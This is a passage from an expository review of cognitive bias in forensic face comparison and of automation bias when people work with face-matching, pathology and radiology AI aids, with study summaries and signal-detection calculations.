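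The original procedure, Linear Sequential Unmasking, is "linear" because the examiner works from the evidence towards the suspect. She analyses the trace alone, writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's sample. The procedure also restricts how far she may revise her first analysis afterwards (*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*). Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extended the idea from such comparisons to expert decisions in general, because the order in which people receive information can change what they decide.

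The expanded version orders information by three criteria. Biasing power is how strongly an item pushes someone towards a particular conclusion. Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on who interprets it, and relevance is how much the task needs it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet on which each item gets a rating from 1 to 5. High ratings are bad, so the worksheet in effect scores subjectivity and irrelevance. Their suggested ratings, which draw on published experiments, include these:

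| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crime-scene sample itself | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's sample | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint database search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A verified alibi | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A very poor crime-scene sample can rate 5 for subjectivity. Applied to a face, the procedure would run as follows.

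1. A case manager, who will not compare the faces, lists every item in the file and where it came from, then rates each one.
2. The manager removes whatever the comparison does not need, such as the confession, the alibi and the candidate's criminal record.
3. The reviewer studies the probe image alone. She records which features are visible and how clearly, before she has seen any candidate.
4. She then sees the candidate's photograph, compares the two images and records her conclusion.
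5. Any relevant but biasing information comes last. In a database search, a colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates, and the reviewer sees the original ranks and scores only after her own comparison.
6. If the late information changes her mind, she keeps the earlier conclusion on file and writes down the reason for the change.

Bruner and Potter's result suggests refining the third step. A reviewer can form a wrong impression from a blurred face even without seeing the case file, so she should describe what is visible ("left ear partly hidden, dark patch on the chin") without guessing what the patch is.

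It is better to remove irrelevant facts than to ask the reviewer to disregard them. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) cites a meta-analysis with 8,474 participants in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even though they were told to ignore it. The manager needs to know the task well enough to decide what is irrelevant. Dillon's claim that he was at work that day would not have helped a reviewer compare the two faces. But the scar he says he described to the investigator was relevant, because a reviewer could have looked for it in the images. The reviewer should also have the dates of the photographs, since people age and grow beards.

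The ratings are informed judgements. Quigley-McBride and colleagues do not specify how high a score should be before a laboratory withholds an item altogether, and they acknowledge that such a limit would be hard to set for every kind of case.

### The case for giving reviewers context

Some researchers object that context can make decisions more accurate, and the Bayesian example partly supports them. Someone deciding whether a blurred face is the suspect's will be right more often if she makes proper use of a reliable alibi. Stewart and Kukucka nevertheless call the argument "dangerously misguided". They reply that a reviewer who reaches the right answer from the case file has added nothing from the images, but a court is likely to assume that she has and may count the same evidence twice.

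The facts of a case can be counted twice even when the reviewer reasons correctly. Suppose the facts raise the chance that a suspect is the man on the recording from 10 to 50 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 9, and the blurred image has a ratio of 2. A reviewer who knows these facts multiplies the two ratios and reports a combined ratio of 18. Starting from 10 per cent, that gives the correct answer, 67 per cent. But the investigator has already used the facts to reach 50 per cent. If he takes the reviewer's report to be about the image alone, he multiplies his even odds by 18 and arrives at 95 per cent.

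The objectors are right that the context made the reviewer's own answer more accurate. The error came when a second person combined her answer with facts she had already used to reach it. Where someone else will weigh the whole case, as in most police investigations, she should report only what the images support and let that person consider the alibi.

This division of labour does not suit every reviewer. A guard who must decide within seconds whether a dark shape is a handgun has nobody to combine the evidence for him. If he knows that a theatre company is rehearsing in the building with prop weapons, he should use that knowledge. At most, the procedure can provide a separate record of what the image showed, so that a later investigator can distinguish it from what he already knew.

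Withholding information from a reviewer also risks leaving out something essential. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in their *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, discuss the autopsy of George Floyd, who died in 2020 after a Minneapolis police officer knelt on his neck. The pathologist declined to watch the video of the restraint before the autopsy to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that an investigation of a sudden death in custody should begin with the circumstances, and that nobody should hide them from the pathologist.

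To find out which facts are distorting a judgement, they propose changing the identities of the people involved, keeping the events the same, and asking whether the conclusion would change. In Floyd's case, they imagine a large black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman. A face reviewer could more simply ask whether she would still accept the match if the candidate were a schoolteacher with no record. The exercise depends on her honesty about an imagined case, so it is a weaker safeguard than never showing her the record.

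### How far the procedure has been tested

The most direct test of the sequencing step used a criminal risk assessment rather than images. Oberlader and Verschuere asked 308 people, mostly without experience of such work, to assess the risk that a fictional sex offender would reoffend. Everyone filled in a short standard checklist and learned that the man's score put him at below-average risk. They then said how closely they would follow that score in their own assessment. Some participants received only the facts needed for the checklist. Others also read irrelevant facts, either before filling in the checklist or between filling it in and giving their assessment.

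The irrelevant facts led people to depart from the score, and the timing of those facts made no apparent difference. The researchers had registered their plan in advance and used a Bayes factor, which compares two hypotheses much as a likelihood ratio does. The results were about six times as probable if the delay had no effect as if it reduced the bias.

Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who helped develop LSU-E and its worksheet, objected that the procedure would have excluded the irrelevant facts altogether. They added that real assessors do not receive the correct score, and that the design could not show how individual judgements changed along the way. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that complete exclusion is unrealistic because psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on which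 facts to consider. They accepted that other parts of LSU-E, such as the record of each change of mind, and the procedure as a whole still need testing.

The critics' main objection is persuasive for face review, where a case manager can usually withhold a confession or a criminal record from the reviewer permanently. The experiment supports withholding irrelevant facts, because participants who never saw them followed the score more closely. But a reviewer needs the candidate's photograph to do her job, and some agencies will want her to see the machine's score eventually. A case manager can only delay these items, and the experiment gives reason to doubt that delay will protect the reviewer's final answer. Participants gave only one assessment, at the end, so the experiment did not test the value of keeping an earlier conclusion on file.

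Laboratories that adopt the procedure gain credibility even if it doesn't work. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they heard that she had followed steps to limit bias. If those steps only delayed the information, the jurors may have trusted her more than the evidence justified.

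## How a machine verdict shifts the reading of one pair of images

A case manager can keep a confession out of the reviewer's file, but the machine's verdict is harder to hide because it is often the reason the reviewer was given the images. At an automated passport gate, the operator's screen shows how well the traveller's face matches the passport photograph. This advice is concurrent, meaning it arrives with the images, before the operator has formed a judgement. Researchers can imitate it by putting the word "same" or "different" beside two faces and checking whether people's answers change with the word.

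### Labels that people could not ignore

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled three experiments on passport gates. In the first, 30 students at the University of Kent judged 210 pairs of faces. Each pair combined a controlled portrait with a smaller student-card photograph, in which pose, lighting and expression were not controlled. Impostors were rare, as they are at a border, and only 15 pairs showed two different people. A coloured label in the corner was right for 60 per cent of the pairs, wrong for 20 per cent and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers told the students that most labels were right but some were wrong, and told them to ignore every label.

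In the second experiment, 30 other students saw the same pairs and the same mix of labels. This time the researchers told them only to check each pair carefully before deciding, because some labels were wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both experiments.

| Instruction | What the pair showed | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
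| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who tried to ignore the labels still did 8 or 9 percentage points worse with a wrong label than with a right one. For those who tried to check the labels, the gap was about 20 points. Students did worst on strangers labelled "same", the case a border operator most needs to catch. They judged 48 per cent of those pairs correctly, no better than chance, though this figure comes from only 90 judgements, three per student. They did hardly any better on strangers correctly labelled "different" than on those labelled "unresolved", so for pairs of strangers the labels did almost nothing except harm.

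In the third experiment, the labels contained no errors for the first two-thirds of the session, and for the first third the students also learned after each answer whether they were right. When wrong labels appeared in the final third, students scored 25 points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on pairs of strangers. The 39-point gap depends on a single mislabelled pair per student, so its exact size means little. But overall, students in this experiment did significantly worse on wrong labels than those who had tried to ignore the labels. An operator who has seen no mistakes from a gate for weeks may be in a similar position.

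The students didn't simply copy the labels, though. In the second experiment they rejected nearly a quarter of the correct ones.

### Distraction or a different standard

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels may have drawn attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this idea with signal detection theory in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. Distraction should lower sensitivity (d′), whereas a label that only makes people more inclined to give one answer should shift only the criterion (c).

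Researchers recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and excluded 33 who got easy pairs of celebrity faces wrong. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from −3 (certain the people were different) to 3 (certain they were the same). One group saw no labels. A second group saw labels they believed came from a computer, and a third saw labels they believed came from a person. In these two groups, half of the volunteers saw a given pair labeled "same person" and the other half saw it labeled "different people".

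Ratings averaged 0.39 of a point higher when the label was "same person". The abstract describes the shift as a full step on the scale, but that is true only of the cut-offs near the middle, around "I am not sure". In the next table, an answer is an acceptance if the volunteer was at least somewhat certain that the faces matched.

| Label | Hit rate | False-match rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
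| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The criterion clearly differed between the two labels, but the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance. A second measure of sensitivity, which uses every cut-off on the scale, was also almost the same with and without labels. These results are good evidence against a large effect of distraction, but they don't rule out a small one, since sensitivity was lowest under the "same person" label.

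When the researchers asked the volunteers whether they trusted a human to identify someone, 18 per cent answered "no", compared with 8 per cent for a computer. But the label had about the same effect whichever source the volunteers were given. Changing it from "different people" to "same person" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points when it supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when it supposedly came from a person. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a response to any earlier verdict. If so, an agency would gain little by showing reviewers a colleague's answer instead of the machine's.

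### When a mask hides half the face

During the pandemic, much of the same team repeated the experiment with faces that were harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, analysed the answers of 150 people from the Washington area. In Study 1, 49 people saw 12 pairs of uncovered faces without labels, 51 saw the same pairs with labels, and 50 saw labelled pairs in which the researchers had drawn a grey mask over the lower part of the right-hand face. A fictional algorithm supplied the labels, which were random and right half the time.

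| Faces | Label | Correct | Hit rate | False-match rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | None | 77% | 69% | 14% | 1.56 | 0.29 |
| Uncovered | "Different people" | 79% | 75% | 16% | 1.66 | 0.15 |
| Uncovered | "Same person" | 81% | 82% | 21% | 1.74 | −0.06 |
| One masked | "Different people" | 70% | 52% | 13% | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| One masked | "Same person" | 63% | 59% | 33% | 0.67 | 0.10 |

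The false-match rate for unmasked faces was 16 per cent under the "different people" label and 21 per cent under the "same person" label, a difference that could be due to chance. For masked faces, the rates were 13 and 33 per cent, a significantly larger difference.

The values of d′ and c for the masked faces follow from the hit and false-match rates. Under the "different people" label, z(0.52) is 0.05 and z(0.13) is −1.13, so:

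d′ = 0.05 − (−1.13) = 1.18

c = −½[0.05 + (−1.13)] = 0.54

Under the "same person" label, z(0.59) is 0.23 and z(0.33) is −0.44, so:

d′ = 0.23 − (−0.44) = 0.67

c = −½[0.23 + (−0.44)] = 0.11

The published values differ by 0.01 in places because the researchers used unrounded data. On their figures, the criterion gap between the two labels was 0.21 for uncovered faces and 0.45 for masked ones, so the masks more than doubled it. Because nobody judged masked faces without a label, the experiment can't show how much of the gap for masked faces came from "same person" making people more willing to accept a pair and how much came from "different people" making them less willing.

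With masks, it is also less clear that only the criterion moved. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.19 while the criterion fell from 0.55 to 0.10, the hit rate would have risen to about 69 per cent and the false-match rate to about 24 per cent. Instead, the "same person" label led to far more false matches than that and few extra hits. People may have become worse at telling the faces apart when a mask covered half of one face and the pair was labelled "same person". But each person judged only about three pairs of each kind under each label, and the uncertainty ranges for the two sensitivities overlap, so this could be chance.

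The masks made people less accurate without making them less confident. Among those who saw labels, accuracy averaged about 80 per cent on uncovered faces and 66 per cent on masked ones. Average confidence, measured as distance from "I am not sure" in either direction, was 1.88 out of 3 in both groups, just short of "mostly certain". Barragan and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not track how much of their answer comes from the faces and how much from the algorithm. An agency that asks for a second opinion only when a reviewer feels unsure could miss many of these errors.

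### Did the faces look different?

A change in the measured criterion can mean that reviewers demand less resemblance before calling a match, or that the pairs look more alike to them. Suppose the label "same person" makes every pair look slightly more alike, whether or not the faces match. Both bell curves then shift towards higher similarity, the distance between them stays the same, and more of each curve lies above the reviewer's old cutoff. Her hits and false matches rise exactly as they would if the curves had not moved and she had lowered the cutoff, so d′ and c are the same in either case.

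Howard and colleagues describe their result in two ways. In their introduction, they write that the algorithm's information shifts the "perception of face similarity", but in their conclusion they place the bias at "higher levels of decision making". Their numbers are compatible with either description.

Kent students told to ignore the labels still showed a gap about half as large as under the instruction to check. This suggests that some of the labels' influence is involuntary, though some students may have chosen to use them anyway because they knew most were right. A more direct test would ask people to judge something the label gives no advice about, such as the distance between the eyes in each picture. If the label changed those estimates too, a lower standard for saying "same" could not be the whole explanation.

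People may also have been using the advice sensibly. A reviewer who thinks the machine is usually right should accept a weaker resemblance when it says "same" and demand a stronger one when it says "different". The bell-curve model gives the ideal size of this adjustment. Suppose she believes that the machine is right with probability p on both kinds of pair, and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Her criterion should then differ between the two labels by:

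criterion gap = (2 ÷ d′) × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Because the formula divides by d′, the label should shift her judgment further when she finds the faces harder to tell apart.

In Barragan and colleagues' experiment, sensitivity averaged across the two labels was about 1.70 for uncovered faces and 0.93 for masked ones. If people believed the machine was right 55 per cent of the time, the formula gives criterion gaps of 0.24 for uncovered faces and 0.43 for masked ones, close to the measured gaps of 0.21 and 0.45. People could therefore have trusted the machine equally in both conditions and still have followed it more when the faces were masked. They would have trusted it very little, since believing it was right three times in four should have produced a gap of about 1.3 even without masks.

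Barragan and colleagues did not make this calculation. It treats each group as one average person, so it could hide a few people who copied every label among many who ignored them. Still, as with prior expectations about a case, a larger shift on worse images does not in itself show worse reasoning. The confidence ratings are harder to reconcile with sensible use of the labels, because someone who can see less of a face, and has only a barely reliable hint to make up for it, should be less certain of her answer.

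In other experiments, people used good advice poorly. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, told participants, truthfully, that a simulated system was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs. Participants would have scored higher by copying its answers than they did by combining them with their own. In Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, people also overruled many correct machine decisions. Measured against the formula, these people gave the machine too little weight. Yet they also failed to correct many of its mistakes, so telling reviewers to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

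### Why researchers use random labels

A real system mostly labels a pair "same" when the faces look alike, and people would accept many of those pairs without the label. Comparing people's answers under the system's own labels would therefore mix the label's influence with that of the faces. Howard, Barragan and their colleagues avoided this by showing each pair to some people labeled "same" and to others labeled "different". Since both groups saw the same pairs, any systematic difference in their answers had to come from the label.

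The drawback of random labels is that they carry no information, so following them can't improve accuracy on average. If both kinds of pair count equally, people in the masked condition were right on about 73 per cent of correctly labelled pairs and about 60 per cent of wrongly labelled ones. The labels were right half the time, so overall accuracy was about 66 per cent. If the labels had been right 95 per cent of the time and people had reacted to them in the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 72 per cent. A useless system and a helpful one can therefore influence people to the same degree, and an experiment with random labels can't show which kind an agency has bought.

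People would probably also react somewhat differently to an accurate system. The Kent students made more errors on wrong labels after a long run of correct ones, and in Barragan and colleagues' second study the criterion gap was smaller when people were given a figure for the algorithm's accuracy. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed German students the verdicts of a real system that was right on about 93 per cent of pairs. The students did better overall than without advice, but much worse when the system was wrong.

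Labels may also make people readier to declare a match in general, whatever each label says. *Optimizing face-matching with artificial intelligence (AI) through trust calibration* (Ng, 2024) reports an experiment in which 35 participants saw labels that were wrong for 30 per cent of 40 pairs, while 32 saw none. Sensitivity was almost identical, at 0.83 with labels and 0.86 without, but the criterion was −0.26 with labels and −0.01 without, where a negative value means a leaning towards "same". A tendency to follow each label should not have caused this shift, because half of the labels said "same" and half said "different". Participants whose labels were always right showed a weaker shift in the same direction, which could be chance. They were also no better at telling the faces apart than people without labels, although an earlier pilot study by Ng had found a benefit from reliable labels.

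The wrong labels in these experiments also differ from a real system's mistakes. Barragan and colleagues write that a modern commercial algorithm would have classified all their pairs correctly. They expect such an algorithm's false matches to be much harder for people to detect, because the two strangers would probably share conspicuous features. A wrong "same" label might have more influence on such pairs, because the reviewer would see less evidence against it. Masks, however, mainly cause algorithms to miss true matches, so most wrong labels for masked travellers would be "different", and the jump in false matches from 13 to 33 per cent would apply to fewer of the machine's errors.

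In both Maryland experiments, half of the pairs showed two different people, a higher share than at a real checkpoint. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites work by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed about 25 per cent of non-matching pairs when these made up half of the set, and nearly 50 per cent when they made up a tenth. Border staff may therefore miss more impostors than the Maryland participants did, whether or not they see a machine's label.

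In Ng's final experiment, face-matching professionals and novices both did worse on pairs where the machine's advice was wrong.

### From masks to blurred images

Masks make faces harder to compare, but not in the same way as blur. A mask hides the mouth and chin but leaves the eyes sharp, so the reviewer knows which features she cannot compare. Blur weakens detail across the whole face and leaves ambiguous marks, such as a grey smudge that she could take for the candidate's scar. The label may therefore have more influence on blurred faces than on masked ones, though blur may also make people cautious in a way that the masks did not.

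Published experiments that show people the same blurred face pairs with opposite machine labels are hard to find. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) comes fairly close, but its participants classified photographs distorted with visual noise, not pairs of faces, and they made a first choice before seeing a recommendation from a real image classifier. The experiment also used only the two heaviest of four available noise levels, so it did not compare degraded pictures with clear ones.

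A direct test would show participants the same face pairs at several levels of blur, with a "same" label for some participants, a "different" label for others and no label for the rest. Merino and colleagues' mugshot test already had much of this design, but its participants never saw the machine's answers. A repeat could show the answers to some participants and not to others.

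## Whether machine advice corrects or reinforces a first impression

The label experiments compare groups of people, so they show how far a machine's answer moves judgement on average, but not what a particular reviewer would have answered alone. The effect of advice on her depends on that answer. A correct verdict can fix a mistake she would have made, but if she would have been right anyway, it can only make her more confident.

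### Four combinations of reviewer and machine

Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of a blurred face and a candidate's photograph, and then sees the machine's verdict.

| Reviewer's first impression | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Advice confirms a correct answer | Advice can mislead her |
| Wrong | Advice can correct her | Advice can entrench her mistake |

When the reviewer and the machine are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer, so nothing on the screen prompts her to look again. If she had been thinking of calling the image inconclusive, the machine's agreement may settle her doubts. Rosenbacke calls this "false confirmation". *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes Rosenbacke's study of medical professionals who assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost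 none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after the AI had agreed with it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The physicians had already made those errors, so the AI did not necessarily cause them, but it failed to catch them.

Researchers need to know a reviewer's unaided answer to tell whether the AI misled her or she would have been wrong anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so the count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone.

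### When a reviewer improves on the machine

Suppose a machine is right on 92.5 per cent of pairs. The reviewer follows it 95 per cent of the time when it is right, and rejects its answer 40 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If she must say "same" or "different", rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so the accuracy of the two together is:

(0.925 × 0.95) + (0.075 × 0.40) = 0.909

In 1,000 pairs, the reviewer corrects 30 of the machine's 75 mistakes but overturns about 46 of its 925 right answers, so her review leaves more errors than the machine would have made alone.

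To find out when a reviewer beats the machine, let p be the machine's accuracy, a the share of right answers she follows, and r the share of wrong answers she rejects. She beats it if pa + (1 − p)r is greater than p, which rearranges to:

r ÷ (1 − a) > p ÷ (1 − p)

In other words, more than half of her overrulings must be right. For the machine in the example, the right-hand side is about 12.3, so a reviewer who overrules 5 per cent of its right answers must catch at least 62 per cent of its wrong ones to improve accuracy. A better machine is harder to improve on. If the machine were right 97.6 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would lower accuracy even if she caught every mistake.

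This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the machine has called all 1,000 pairs "same", and the police will arrest anyone whose match the reviewer accepts. She has prevented 30 false matches but rejected about 46 true ones. An agency that considers a false match at least twice as harmful as a missed one should prefer her answers to the machine's.

The value of p must also come from the queue she actually reviews. In the hypothetical database search at the start, only about 4 in 100 high-scoring faces belonged to the right person, so even a mediocre reviewer would do better than accepting them all.

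### People working with an accurate face matcher

Carragher and Hancock tested whether people could do better than an accurate machine. In five experiments, adults in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces online without help and then another 84 of equal difficulty. In the second half, a simulated system's answer appeared below the question for some participants, while a control group saw only the word "offline". The researchers told participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each group the system helped.

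| Simulated system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict with similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| People told its accuracy | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| People not told its accuracy | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong on pairs easy for people | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on pairs hard for people | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
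| Poor system, people told its accuracy | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, people not told its accuracy | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate system helped people do better than they had alone, while the control groups did not improve. But no group performed as well as the accurate system it used. Neither the similarity score nor knowing the system's accuracy made a reliable difference.

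The 92.9 per cent accurate system labelled 78 of the 84 pairs correctly, while people who knew its accuracy got about 70.6 right on average. They must have overruled about 7 of its correct labels if they corrected none of its six errors, and about 13 if they corrected all six. Even by correcting every error, they could have beaten the system only if they overruled fewer than six correct labels.

Carragher and Hancock expected people to outperform the system that made its mistakes on easy pairs. At least 89 per cent of people had judged each of these pairs correctly without help, so the errors should have been obvious. Wrong answers from the system still lowered accuracy on these pairs, though less than on hard pairs, so some people accepted mistakes they would probably have avoided alone.

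The poor system did not significantly harm performance, even when participants had heard only that it would be right on "most" trials. They may have noticed its many mistakes and stopped relying on it. The participants were paid volunteers looking at fairly good photographs. A reviewer of blurred images would find it harder to notice that a system was unreliable.

### How far pathologists moved towards the machine

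When the answer is a number, a reviewer can move part of the way towards the machine's advice. If she first estimates 40 per cent, the machine gives 70 and she settles on 55, she has moved half the distance, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. This halves her error from 30 points to 15 if the true figure is 70, but introduces an error of 15 points if it is 40.

Rosbach and colleagues used a different version of the weight in their experiment with 28 pathology experts and 20 tissue images. They divided the size of the expert's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. This gives 0.5 in the example above, but it ignores the direction of the shift. If an expert moved away from the machine's advice, from 40 to 25, the original formula would give −0.5, while theirs would give 0.25, as if she had partly followed the advice.

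On their measure, the average weight was 0.51. With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But the advice did not clearly improve the decision that matters clinically, whether a sample contains the 25 per cent of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of this cut-off, which corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and overturned a right one 38 times. Average error can still fall, because moving from 80 per cent to a true value of 70 improves the estimate without changing the decision.

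Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as a 7 per cent rate of automation bias. They divided by all 560 assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share must be higher among cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

However, some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts made the two estimates at least two weeks apart, and no comparison group made the second one without the AI's help. An expert who says 27 per cent one week could easily say 23 two weeks later. The lack of a comparison group also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the AI and the expert assessed the same cells. A fresh estimate would tend to be close to an accurate prediction even if the expert ignored it.

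The researchers used a regression to estimate how much the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction each contributed to the final answer. When the AI was closer to the truth than the expert, the weights were 0.74 for its prediction and 0.26 for the first estimate. When the AI was further from the truth, its prediction had a weight of 0.30 and the first estimate 0.64. The experts seem to have recognised much of the bad advice but failed to disregard it, although a fresh look at the tissue would account for part of this pattern.

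For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown, and the picture blurred after 7.5 seconds. The average weight was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. Experts abandoned a right judgement after wrong advice 19 times in each condition, but their final estimates in those cases were 27.8 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

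More experienced experts changed their judgments less in response to advice. The researchers sorted participants into four bands, from under five years of experience to over fifteen, and the weight they gave the advice fell by about 0.06 with each step up. This protects experienced experts from bad advice but also makes them slower to accept good advice. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the experiment provides little evidence about beginners.

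### Agreement with an expert's own mistake

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* uses estimates from the same 28 experts to examine false confirmation. Rosbach and colleagues took cases in which the expert's first and assisted estimates were both more than five points from the truth. They then compared advice within 15 points of the first estimate with advice further away. In the group with close advice, they kept only cases where the AI erred in the same direction as the expert.

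| | Close advice | Distant advice |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that agreement with the AI triggers confirmation bias. Experts gave more weight to advice that resembled their own mistake and were more confident afterwards.

The way the researchers chose cases could have produced much of this difference in weights. Suppose an expert's first estimate was far too high, the AI gave an accurate figure 30 points lower, and she accepted it. Her final answer would be nearly correct, so the researchers would have excluded the case. They therefore left out many of the cases in which distant advice had the most influence. This could not happen with close advice, because the AI was always wrong in those cases and an expert who adopted its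 figure stayed in the sample.

A large gap between the expert's estimate and the machine's can also be a good reason to doubt the machine, as when it reports 80 per cent tumour cells and the expert sees mostly healthy tissue. Experts' higher confidence when the estimates are close could also arise simply because the images are easy to read, which makes close estimates more likely.

The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen the confirmation effect, but they concluded that it had weakened it. For each extra point between the AI's prediction and an expert's first estimate, the final answer lay 0.65 points further from the prediction without the countdown and 0.56 points further with it. However, an expert who always moves 35 per cent of the way towards the prediction, whether it is close or distant, leaves 65 per cent of the gap. If she moves 44 per cent of the way when she is hurried,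 she leaves 56 per cent. The countdown may simply have made experts rely more on all advice.

It is still plausible that people favour advice that agrees with them. The paper cites an experiment by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists were more willing to accept AI recommendations that matched their own judgement. But the pathology results are weak evidence that agreement with a machine makes an expert's existing mistake worse.

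### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

An experiment from 2023 found a much larger effect of wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. They were always right for the first 10 mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

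| Radiologists' experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, so it's unclear how many of their errors the suggestions caused. The researchers also simulated the system and chose its error rate.

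In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues used a commercial system and its real mistakes. Nine radiologists in Munich read 20 brain scans twice, once with the system and once without it, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the system had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery). The unaided readings showed what each radiologist thought of those places without the mark.

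The system's false marks strongly affected the three trainees in the study. Without the system, they were certain in 19 of 30 judgements that the falsely marked places contained no aneurysm. With it, that number fell to 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these places instead of 9. But the system also corrected the trainees' misses, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 per cent.

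The three most experienced radiologists were certain that no aneurysm was present in 19 of 30 judgements, both with and without the system. This seems to conflict with the mammography result, where very experienced readers also did badly after wrong suggestions. With only three people, Kim and colleagues could easily have missed an effect. Their system also gave more specific advice, marking a place on the scan where a specialist may recognise a harmless loop, while a wrong mammogram category gives her less to check.

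Two of the radiologists said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted. Advice can therefore change what someone does without changing what she believes she sees. A border officer who fears blame for overruling the machine may also act on advice she doubts, and training her to compare faces would not remove that fear.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, also reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for revising their ratings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had missed and sometimes said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A colleague may take confidence gained this way as a sign that the trainee saw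 the finding clearly, even though it adds no new information about the image.

### Separate judgements, combined afterwards

Carragher and Hancock discuss an alternative called fusion, in which the reviewer and the machine judge the pair separately and a formula takes a weighted average of their answers. They cite Phillips and colleagues (2018), who found that combining human and algorithm judgements this way can be more accurate than either alone.

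Averaging helps because the errors partly cancel. A reviewer may be misled by a new haircut that hardly affects the machine, while an odd camera angle may cause trouble for the machine but not for her. If their errors are unrelated and the formula weights each correctly, signal detection theory gives the sensitivity of the combination:

d′ combined = √(d′ reviewer² + d′ machine²)

In Carragher and Hancock's experiment with the 92.9 per cent system and known accuracy, people alone had a sensitivity of 1.70 and the system 2.93. The formula gives 3.39 for the two combined, or about 95.5 per cent correct if the combination leans towards neither "same" nor "different". This is a theoretical best case, because Carragher and Hancock did not test fusion. People who saw the system's answer and weighed it themselves reached 2.28 and were right 84.0 per cent of the time.

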